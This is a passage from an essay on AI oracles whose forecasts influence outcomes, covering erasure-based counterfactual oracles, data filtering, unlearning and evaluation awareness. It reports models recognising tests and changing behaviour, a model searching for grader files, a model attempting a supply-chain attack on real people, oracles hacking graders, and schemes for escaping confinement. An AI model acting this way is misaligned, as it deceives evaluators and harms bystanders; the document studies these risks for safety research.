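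In some ways, this is better than what an oracle does when it optimizes its score with full knowledge of its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues consider learners that repeatedly choose a forecast while treating the true probability as given. Under suitable conditions, these learners reach self-consistent answers or come close to them. Which answer they reach depends on incidental factors such as the starting point, not on which answer would score best. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a model could be safer because its predictions are honest and it doesn't choose among self-consistent answers to serve a goal.

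The earlier examples support them. In the mild-reaction example, the best-scoring forecast was a false 0, whereas retraining leads to a correct 0.3. For the bank, the best-scoring forecast was 0.98. An ignorant oracle trained on years when nobody published forecasts would start at 0.2 and settle at 0.1, so the bank would probably survive. But if its data came from a panic in which 60% of similar banks failed, it would forecast 0.6 and start a run. Retraining would then keep the forecast high.

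The starting point doesn't always matter. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes with one part the model can't influence and another proportional to its prediction. One example is the time people spend watching a video, which depends on the video's quality and on how prominently a platform displays it. Suppose quality alone accounts for 3 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 2 more because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Plain retraining would make the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions and proves that, if the penalty is big enough, retraining converges from any starting point to predictions proportional to the part the model can't influence.

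This is reassuring for a platform that only needs to rank videos, but less so for an oracle. With a penalty of the size Hardt suggests, the model in this example predicts 1 minute and people watch for 5. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties because a penalized score stops rewarding honest reports even when the forecast has no influence. Hardt's proportional reactions also allow at most one self-consistent forecast, except in a special case, so the theorem can't be used to determine which of the bank's two answers retraining would reach.

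### An oracle that assumes it has no effect

Stuart Armstrong simulated an oracle that wrongly assumes its output has no effect. At each of 10,000 steps, the oracle announces a number between −5 and 5 and then observes an outcome whose average and spread both depend on that number. Its error is the squared difference between the number and the outcome. Its first announcement is random, and each later one is the average of all the outcomes it has seen so far.

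Armstrong's reaction function has two self-consistent announcements, −2 and 4, for which the average outcome equals the announcement. Outcomes vary much more after an announcement of 4, so the expected error is 16 there and 1 at −2. The lowest error without cheating is 0.25, at −2.5, because the outcome after that announcement barely varies, even though the announcement is off by half a unit.

In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, the oracle settled at 4, the self-consistent answer with the larger error. In the other 30.7%, it got stuck at the lower limit of −5, where its error was 9. It never settled at −2, because outcomes move nearby announcements further away. An announcement of −1.5 produces an average outcome of −1, so the next announcements are higher, and they keep rising until they reach 4. Above 4, the average outcome is lower than the announcement, so the announcements fall back towards 4. An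 announcement of −3 produces an average outcome of −4, so the announcements fall until they reach the limit, where the average outcome is −8. Numbers below −2 make up 30% of the permitted range, close to the share of runs that got stuck.

In both groups, the oracle's error was lower early in the run than after it had settled. The oracle couldn't correct this because it never compared the errors that followed different announcements. The percentages depend on the curve Armstrong drew, so we can't use them to estimate how often real systems would reach a bad outcome.

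Armstrong also tested oracles that did make this comparison, by trying every permitted number and keeping the one with the lowest average error. An oracle limited to whole numbers settled on −2 or −3, with an error of 1. An oracle that could use steps of 0.1 found −2.5 but chose 2.5, where Armstrong had put a zero-error answer to represent hacking the set-up or tricking a person. The ignorant oracle was far less accurate, but it never settled on 2.5.

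### When people act on a model's guesses in secret

Byrnes's stock example shows how a model's ignorance of itself can cause self-fulfilling predictions. A model receives share prices and related information and keeps learning from its mistakes. People secretly watch its internal guesses. If it keeps predicting that a share will rise and the share doesn't, they decide the share is undervalued and buy it, which raises the price. If it keeps predicting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares.

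The model's predictions that a share will rise now tend to come true, while its predictions that one will fall often turn out wrong. Training therefore makes it predict falls less and less often, until it stops predicting them. This happens even though the model has no goal of raising prices and no information that people are buying shares because of its predictions. Byrnes couldn't think of a catastrophe from this that didn't sound far-fetched, but still thought it was probably dangerous.

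Byrnes suggests three remedies. People could leave the model alone while it learns, then switch off learning permanently and study what it knows. They could look at its guesses but never act on them in a way that affects its later data. Or they could tell the model what they saw and did, so that it learns that the price rose because people read its guess and bought the share. The third remedy conflicts with the ban on self-knowledge because it corrects the model's false beliefs about the market by telling it about its own influence. Byrnes admits that the model could still make mistakes early in training, but expects it to reach correct beliefs eventually.

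### Drift and steering

The ignorant oracle in Armstrong's simulation and the model in the stock example both drift, meaning that repeated updating moves them towards an answer that was not selected for its effects. A steering oracle would choose a different answer if that answer better served its goal. If Armstrong had lowered the error at −2 still further, an oracle that compared errors would have had more reason to announce −2, but the ignorant oracle would still have moved to 4.

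Self-unawareness prevents the most direct form of steering, in which a system compares answers it knows to be its own, whether it aims for accuracy or has a hidden goal. However, an oracle that doesn't know about itself can still give the same answer as one that steers. One commenter on an earlier post by Maxwell imagined an oracle that believes a certain metal box always makes the self-fulfilling prediction that leads to the most paperclips. The box is in fact the oracle. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to last a century, and their efforts to protect the records depend on the answer. The oracle predicts that the box will give the lowest self-consistent probability, because the person will then keep more paper records and need more paperclips. It reports that figure, which proves correct. The oracle has no goal of increasing paperclip use, but its answer makes its mistaken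 belief about the box true.

Drift can favor a particular outcome even if nobody chose it. Another commenter considered a learner that predicts either A or B. A happens 99% of the time when the learner predicts it, and B always happens when the learner predicts it. The learner assumes that each outcome has a fixed frequency and predicts each one as often as it expects it to occur. If it predicts B in half of all rounds, B happens in 50.5% of them, so it starts predicting B slightly more often. Eventually it predicts only B, although predicting A was almost as self-fulfilling. If B were a bank run, the learner would end up causing one every time, without knowing that it had made a prediction.

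## Can a model be kept from learning that it is a model whose answers are read?

A self-unaware oracle may drift, but it can't compare its own answers by their effects, so its ignorance would be useful if it lasted. Developers could try to preserve that ignorance by removing text about AI from the training data, giving the model no memory between queries, or never feeding its outputs back to it. They could also train the model normally and then make it forget what it learned about itself.

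### Two links

Byrnes identified two kinds of knowledge that link a system to the effects of its answers: knowledge of its own output and knowledge of what follows from that output.

One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* suggested cutting the second link by making sure that no feedback loop carries information about the system back to it. The commenter doubted that this was practical, having worked for a company that sold advertising insights. The company had scrubbed its users' data well enough to meet the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes's design cuts the first link, which he saw as a hardware and software design problem, not a data-cleaning one. Engineers might label some variables as the model of the world and others as self-knowledge, and keep the two apart. Even then, a program whose result depends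 on the accidental timing of its steps could leak information about the physical machine into the model.

| Measure | Link it weakens | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing text about AI | Both, in part | Everything else people have written about forecasts and the readers who trust them |
| No memory between queries | The second, so far as it comes from experience | Whatever the model can work out within one query |
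| Never feeding outputs back | The second, so far as it comes from experience | Whatever the model can infer from general knowledge |
| Unlearning self-knowledge | The first | Related facts from which the model can infer it again |

### What ordinary training teaches a model about itself

Situational awareness means that a model knows it is an AI model and knows how people train, test and use it. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) measures this with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model can recognize its own writing or predict its own behaviour, and others whether it can tell if a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, though the best of them, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models further trained as chat assistants scored higher than their base versions,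 which had only learned to predict text, even though they were no better at general knowledge. Some self-knowledge therefore seems to come from the later training, which filtering the original text doesn't change.

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) suggests that a model also has some access to facts about itself that are not in its training text. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would pick a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. If the first model knew itself only through such records, the second should have predicted equally well. But Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly just under half the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly just under a third of the time. The advantage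 disappeared on more complex tasks.

Models have since become much more likely to notice tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The tests differ, so these figures don't form a single trend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text a model writes on the way to an answer. This is close to what a self-unaware design has to keep a model from knowing.

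These rates count how often a model raises the possibility. A model might be able to tell tests from real use without often mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analyses both the propensity and the ability of models to make this distinction.

### Recognizing a test and modelling an effect

A model can recognize that a question comes from a test without considering what its answer would do. If it takes the bank question for a test, it may conclude that no depositor will ever see its answer, and so have less reason to think about runs. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 considered the effects of its answers. It is better evidence about the first link, because a model that wonders whether it is being evaluated already has a concept of itself as something people evaluate.

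The judgment can also be wrong. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a test therefore did not reliably indicate what it could say about consequences.

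Some observations come closer to steering. Hobbhahn describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reason about what the grader will reward. A model that does this and answers accordingly is steering, even if the reader is a program and the effect is a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

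One way to find out is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only dropped from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

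Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. Telling the model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance on safety tests. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and correct and wrong descriptions had opposite effects. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's line also describes what the benchmark measures. If so, knowing that someone will examine the output matters less than believing that they are looking for something in particular. Such a belief is part of the second link because it helps a model predict how a reader will respond to each possible answer.

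### A model without a memory

A model can work out by reasoning that its answers have effects, or it can learn this from experience, which requires feedback. Byrnes imagined developers who ask a predictor to name a promising material for solar cells and then feed it journal articles about whichever material it names. After enough rounds, the predictor could learn that its answer determines what it reads next.

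Several measures would keep a model from learning that its answers are read. Developers can fix all the training data in advance, or restore the network to its earlier state after each answer. They can also put a marker between an answer and any data that depend on it, and clear the model's short-term memory at the marker. Byrnes suggested a way to check this last measure. If the model has learned no connection across the marker, the probability it gives to a pair of passages, one on each side, should equal the product of the probabilities it gives to each separately.

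A model without memory can't test an answer and adjust the next one based on the result. For example, it has no record that a run followed its last answer of 0.98. Removing memory also interrupts the drift caused by repeated questions, but only until developers train the next version on text that includes the model's earlier answers.

Erasing a model's memory between queries does little to stop it from reasoning about the effects of its answers, because it keeps everything it learned in training. If that includes how depositors treat forecasts from AI, a single question about a bank may let it work out that its answer could start a run. Byrnes expected that a system with broad knowledge of the world and some information about its own processing would eventually work out that it was an AI. It could then guess how AI systems interact with others, even if it had never had such an interaction.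 Byrnes wanted to isolate the system's model of the world from all information about how it was being built and used, but couldn't turn this into a precise requirement.

Developers also give up much of this protection to make their products useful. A chatbot reads its own earlier answers and the user's replies whenever a conversation goes beyond one exchange. An agent on a long task sees the results of its previous steps.

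### Removing the text

On other subjects, filtering the training data works fairly well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing biology, using 300 million tokens, or word fragments. Retraining had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

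Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering out medical knowledge became more effective as models grew, although one might expect larger models to fill such gaps more easily. The largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced medical ability just as much and harmed other abilities less.

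In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a filter to remove general discussion of AI from training data, along with text about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI could either act as its developers intended or take a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. A model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, the rates were 40% and 22%. After both models received the same further training, their average scores on seven tests of general ability were 0.49 and 0.48.

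This is encouraging about behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure whether filtering reduced the model's knowledge about itself. Tice and colleagues kept basic knowledge about AI in the data, and their prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant. The result shows only that a model trained on less text about AI behaves differently in the role of an AI.

Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. A developer who cares mainly about behaviour therefore has some reason to teach a model about AI instead of hiding the subject. Tice and colleagues still see a use for selective filtering, because detailed discussions of how monitors read a model's reasoning could help the model infer when somebody is observing it.

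### What a filter leaves behind

A model can sometimes recover a fact that no document in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Another model, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could say whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complex.

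The same thing could happen to a filtered account of AI. If a filter removes every document that mentions language models, the remaining text may still describe data centres that consume as much power as a town, court cases about automated decisions, and office workers whose letters now take seconds to write. A good predictor searches for a common explanation for such facts. Filtering them all out would also remove much of the information an oracle needs about computing and the economy.

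A model can also learn what it is from the query. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when it appeared in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it. An attacker who wants help with biology has to supply a good deal of material, but a developer can tell a model what it is in one sentence, and developers commonly put that sentence at the start of every conversation. Even without it, a question followed by a space for an answer is a clue that someone wants to read one.

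The model itself may be a third source of information about itself, if Binder and colleagues are right that models have some access to their own dispositions. It might learn something about itself by observing its own processing, which it can't do with a subject like viruses. This difference is the main reason to be cautious about extending the successes with biology and medicine to self-knowledge.

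### Making a model forget

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that further training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training on a relevant task can then restore the knowledge. One technique, circuit breaking, goes deeper by scrambling the network's internal activity whenever the unwanted subject comes up. It complemented filtering by offering some protection when the dangerous information was in the prompt. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt.

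*DETER* (2026) describes a method between filtering and unlearning that pushes the model away from learning medical text during the original training, instead of just withholding that text. Applying this pressure to whole documents made medical ability harder to restore later than applying it to individual tokens did, possibly because the token labels were noisy. The largest model had about a billion parameters, and the paper cautions that the trends may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

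These experiments removed knowledge of biology or medicine rather than self-knowledge. Researchers who tried to remove self-knowledge the same way would have trouble checking the result. To find out whether a model knows that it is an AI, a tester has to raise the subject, which gives the model some of the information it is supposed to lack. A model that could still recognize tests might also give the answer the tester hoped for.

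### Models that have never read about AI

Nobody appears to have trained a capable model and shown that it lacks self-knowledge. The nearest candidates are "vintage" language models, which learn only from old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a similar model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text written before 1931. Neither model was built to lack self-knowledge, but a cutoff date removes text about AI more thoroughly than a list of keywords can.

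Even so, later information gets into the training data. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scanned books, but say complete removal is challenging. They report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes printed "Digitized by Google", and that talkie could name the American president of 1936. The Google stamp is the more worrying leak for a self-unaware design, because it is evidence of how the text reached the model.

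Modern influences can also leak in when developers teach a vintage model to answer questions. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes drawing examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then using a modern language model to judge talkie's answers during further training. Luo and colleagues think such feedback inevitably brings in modern habits. They accepted an example answer only if its words came from a historical source passage or a short list of function words. A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, which people then checked for leaks.

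Vintage models are also much weaker than modern ones. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3% right and talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Vintage models also lack a century of science and have less text to learn from, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of lacking self-knowledge. Still, an oracle whose knowledge stops in 1913 would be of little use for questions about a bank today.

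To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured the probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it was lower for events after 1913. This tests the model's knowledge of history, not whether it takes itself for a machine or expects people to act on what it writes. Researchers could test both of these directly, because talkie's developers have released a comparison model with the same architecture and amount of training computation.

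A model that had never encountered the idea of AI might still learn that people read what is written. Books and newspapers from before 1913 describe bank panics and the rumours that spread them. A vintage model answering as a newspaper editor could draw on what editors knew about their readers, including that a gloomy report can start a bank run. It could then predict the effects of its answer despite being wrong about what it is.

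## Can a model be made to answer as if nobody would read the answer?

Developers can let an oracle know that people read its answers, but score it only on answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a counterfactual oracle, because its best strategy is to give the answer that would be correct if nobody were to read it. The oracle must not know which of its answers will go unread, but it may know everything else, including that it is an AI and that its forecasts can start bank runs.

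### The erasure rule

The scheme has four steps.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random process decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer. Call this event E.
3. If E happens, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, takes the true value from a source that the developers chose in advance, and scores the answer.
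4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as negative squared error. The expected reward is the probability of E times the expected score given E. The oracle can't influence E, so only the expected score depends on its answer, and that score is highest when o is the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads o when E happens, so this expected value doesn't depend on o. The oracle therefore has a single best answer and doesn't have to choose among self-consistent ones.

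In the bank example, the probability of failure is 0.2 if nobody hears a forecast.

| Announced probability | Expected squared error if depositors read it | Expected squared error if nobody reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.77 |

The forecast that starts a bank run has the lowest error if depositors read it and the highest if they don't. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.2, its forecast for the case where nobody reads the answer. People usually do read it, which makes the figure slightly wrong.

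The oracle's answers can still influence events under the erasure rule. The oracle can start a run by accident, for example if rumours have already raised the unread probability to 0.6. But it gains nothing from the run, because the rule removes the reward for steering.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the scheme as a coin flip between two modes. In "read mode" the reward is always zero, so no causal arrow leads from the answer to the reward. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Neither mode has a complete path from the answer through its readers to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same idea as two copies of the world, where people read the answer in one copy and the reward comes only from the other.

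Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the rule on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 after the network announced 6.

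People can ask only questions whose answers the automatic system can grade. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased. In 2019 Armstrong ran a competition for good questions, *Contest*, and gave an example about funding research. The funders commit to choosing two teams at random if the answer is erased, funding both for a year and comparing them. The oracle can then name the team it expects to beat its rivals most consistently. One entrant suggested asking what action a committee of people would recommend, and then taking that action. This would make the oracle the core of an agent, although nobody had rewarded it for its effects.

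Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the possible answers. The oracle picks from a list that people have judged safe, such as all messages too short to persuade anyone of anything dangerous. Its reward must depend only on the current question, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. For the same reason, two oracles shouldn't each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer unless someone can check the first half before asking for the second. The design guards against elaborate manipulation, but not against self-fulfilling prophecies. If the list for the bank contained only 0.1 and 0.98, an oracle scored on squared error would still choose 0.98. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing.

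### The same rule as ordinary training

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, asked whether the scheme needed a reward function or could use a plain sequence predictor, which only guesses the next observation from the earlier ones. Armstrong found that a predictor would work. Whenever the developers erase a prediction, they add a marker meaning "erased" to the record. The predictor always gives its best guess of what follows a record that ends with this marker.

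Developers can also use this version to measure influence, by comparing the predictor's guesses with and without the marker. For the bank, the guess with the marker is 0.2. If the guess without it is 0.98, publication could be dangerous. Ordinary code could make the comparison, so nobody would have to read the second figure.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) restated the scheme in machine learning terms. An erased occasion is one that the developers have selected for training. The model learns to match a label that its answer has had no chance to affect. Training never stops, so the model can adapt as the world changes.

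The developers also make their random selection after the model has answered. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that any answer may therefore become a training example. A model that can't predict the selection can't behave well in training and differently in use. Models that recognize tests are less of a problem here, because a scored question and a real one are identical until the answer is complete. However, this guarantees only that the model answers both kinds of question the same way, and an answer that would be right if nobody read it can be wrong once somebody does.

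### Leaks from an unread answer

The argument for the erasure rule assumes that an unread answer affects nothing. In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine and so is not truly independent of the oracle's output. An oracle that could tamper with the grader might get a perfect score without predicting anything. Turner thought that making the grader hard to hack ran into the same problems as confining a dangerous AI. Dai replied that the developers could hold the answer in a memory buffer, produce the label separately and calculate the distance between them with very simple code, which would be much harder to manipulate than a person.

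Dai then noticed that scores can't be used to distinguish a model that tries to make its real error small from one that tries to make the grader print a small number, because the two behave identically until one of them hacks the grader. Even a model that tries to reduce its real error could do so by breaking out and changing the event it was asked about. Dai concluded that developers need a model that minimizes its error while pretending to have no influence on the label, "a rather unnatural kind of agent". This is close to the ban on use that the erasure rule seemed to make unnecessary. Whether training would produce such a model is a separate question.

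A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* pointed out that the rule against looking at erased answers also prevents people from checking for leaks. Erased answers are the only ones for which tampering would earn a reward.

An outsider could also corrupt the grading. Suppose the oracle expects a hostile government or AI to take control of the source of the grader's true values. The best-scoring answer is then whatever the attacker would record as true. The oracle can't tell which of its answers people will read, so it gives that same answer when people will read it. Because of problems like this, Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs both safe and useful.

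### How much can an oracle learn from rare erasures?

If developers erase one answer in a hundred, they get about ten scored forecasts from a thousand questions about next year, and they have to wait a year for those. Erasing more answers would speed up learning but leave people with fewer answers to use.

The zero rewards given when people read the answer may also mislead a learner. With squared error, zero is the best possible score, so a learner that treats these zeros as real scores could count every published answer as perfect. One reply in *problems with counterfactual oracles* is to skip the update whenever people read the answer. Another is to train the model thoroughly before anyone uses it, then rely on occasional erasures to keep it up to date. The critic accepted this but thought it amounted to training a model and then deploying it, which isn't new. The erasures still add scored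 examples from the period when people are using the oracle.

The same critic worried that an oracle that has learned little would answer almost at random, and might happen to produce a message that persuades its readers to release it. Another commenter thought the chance of this was infinitesimal, since nothing in the training favours such messages.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a way to avoid the shortage. The erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses to choose its answer, so people can read every answer it gives. But then no answer actually goes unread, so there are no real cases to show whether the oracle is right about what happens when nobody reads its answer. Suppose it wrongly believed that the bank would have a 0.6 probability of failing if nobody read the answer. Its answer would start a run, and the bank's failure would seem to confirm that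 belief.

### When people react to the erasure

An erasure shows the oracle what happens when someone has asked for an answer and it fails to arrive, not what would happen in a world without oracles. A missing forecast may not affect a small company's profits, but a regulator who relies on a daily forecast of whether a bank will fail will notice when one is missing. She may send inspectors to the bank, or depositors may hear that the forecast is missing and take it as bad news. The oracle learns from these days, so it reports the probability of failure on a day when the forecast is missing.

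The problem is worst where answers matter most. A port authority that erased collision warnings at random would eventually lose a ship, so it would probably exempt urgent warnings from erasure or post extra lookouts whenever it erased an answer. Exempting urgent warnings would leave the oracle with no training on them, while posting lookouts would train it to predict how likely collisions are when extra people are watching for them.

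Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions more generally. People who ask a question know that they will read the answer, so the premise that they never will is already false when they ask.

One entrant in *Contest* proposed a very broad question. If the oracle's answer stays hidden for a week, its users will write the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the oracle has to predict that message. The entrant warned that if a hostile AI arose during that week, it could write the message itself, and people would read it in the case where the answer isn't hidden. With a chain of such oracles, each predicting the messages of the next, an AI decades in the future could send messages back to the present.

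Another commenter noted that the hostile AI would have to give up something in its own world to influence one in which the erasure never happened, and it might not be willing to. The entrant later settled on a precaution in which everyone stops using oracles after an erasure, for as long as the erased forecast covers, and insurance compensates the customers. This breaks the chain, but it makes the period after an erasure even less like ordinary life, because everybody loses their oracle at once.

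### Several oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle may expect this, and its answer will then account for the effects of the second one's answer. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that competition could cause the same problem even if everyone heeded the warning. If several companies run counterfactual oracles and erase answers at different times, each oracle learns from occasions when people are reading the others' answers. Dai asked for a specific example, and the commenter could only sketch one about rival stock market forecasters.

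The bank gives a more exact example. Suppose two companies run oracles A and B, each company independently erases one answer in a hundred, and depositors react to either forecast as they did to the single oracle's. When A's answer is erased, depositors still see B's in 99 cases out of 100. If B announces a figure below 0.5, A's best answer is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.101. If B announces 0.5 or more, A's best answer is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.972. The same holds for B, so the two oracles have two stable outcomes, one where both answer 0.101 and one where both answer 0.972.

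The bank therefore has almost the same self-consistent answers as before. Neither oracle can improve its score by starting a run alone, because nobody reads the answers on which it is scored. The outcome will depend on where they start. But if each treats its own answer as evidence of the other's, as the identical agents studied by Meulemans and colleagues do, both could prefer the run, because their expected squared error is 0.027 at the high figure and 0.091 at the low one.

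The companies could solve this by sharing one random number, so that they erase either both answers or neither. Each oracle would then report 0.2. Without a shared number, they could score only the one occasion in 10,000 when both answers happened to go unread. Either way, competitors would have to cooperate, as would anyone else whose forecasts depositors trust.

### Asking about a world without AI

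People can also state the condition in the question. Maxwell suggested asking a predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its predictions and those of any other powerful predictor. To evaluate a plan, people could then ask what would happen if they carried it out. Byrnes's idea of asking for a cure found by people with no access to an AI oracle works the same way. Both methods work without erasures but depend on the predictor's ability to reason about a world unlike its own.

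*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how this might work with a language model. The paper assumes that developers can't directly tell the model a fact about the world. They can only give it an observation, such as a news report, and the model infers what kind of world would produce it. Because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, a report that they had done so might lead the model to infer something strange, such as that a deceptive AI had already taken over.

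Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to combine the question with erasure. People commit to letting a random number decide whether they look at the output, and the developers ask the model what happens if the number means "don't look". Because people really make this commitment, the imagined world stays fairly normal. But the model might suspect that an AI had tampered with the random number, and people in the predicted world might take a very unlikely number as evidence that they were in a simulation and behave differently.

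They consider other predictors a more serious problem. Even if nobody looks at this model's output, another AI may predict what the output would have been and expect people to act on that prediction. They conclude that the question probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI. Developers could supply reports that a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips, that the price of computing had soared, or even that there had been a nuclear war but enough AI safety researchers had survived to continue their work. These events don't have to be desirable, only plausible enough for the model to treat the reports as true.

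That requirement limits the method. Suppose the model gives odds of 1 in 1,000 that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists, and assumes that such an AI would fake whatever reports the developers use. If the model gives a real disaster odds of 1 in 10,000, a report of one is about ten times as likely to be faked by the AI as to be true. The model will then mostly predict what that AI would want people to read. As real AI becomes more powerful, the model is likely to give higher odds that such an AI exists, which leaves fewer imagined worlds that are safe to ask about.

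Questions about the past avoid some of this, since an answer can't cause something that has already happened. Developers could train a model on data up to a certain date and ask only about the time between that date and the model's creation. But the model may take its own existence into account and favour versions of events that lead to its creation. If similar AIs existed in that period, it might also assume that their outputs would match its own. It could then choose an answer that would be self-fulfilling if those AIs also gave it, even though its own answer can't affect the past.

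### Changing the decision rule instead

LCDT, Shimi and Hubinger's decision rule, makes an agent ignore its effects on other agents' decisions. Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, compared LCDT with a counterfactual oracle in the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. The oracle breaks the first link in the causal chain from an answer to people's decisions, and LCDT breaks the last. The oracle assumes that nobody will read its answer, which is true whenever it is scored. LCDT's assumption that the agent doesn't affect other agents' decisions is false whenever somebody pays attention to the answer.

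One commenter illustrated the trouble this causes with an agent next to someone flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. It initially gives equal probabilities to the person moving the kite left, moving it right and gesturing angrily. LCDT doesn't let it change these probabilities when it considers burning the kite, so it must expect, with a probability of two-thirds, that the person will keep steering a kite that no longer exists. Holtman imagined the person miming the movements while holding a loose rope. He noted that the agent's model would still give every action a score, though possibly a strange one.

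Hubinger accepted that the agent's beliefs were inconsistent but saw little harm in this, because LCDT distorts them only when the agent makes a decision. The commenter replied that such an agent might do people enormous harm for a tiny gain, since it ignores any effect that passes through their choices. It might even delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its future self will act the same way regardless. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not necessarily one that behaves well. An agent that sees no point in deceiving its developers would make these mistakes during training, when the developers could correct them.

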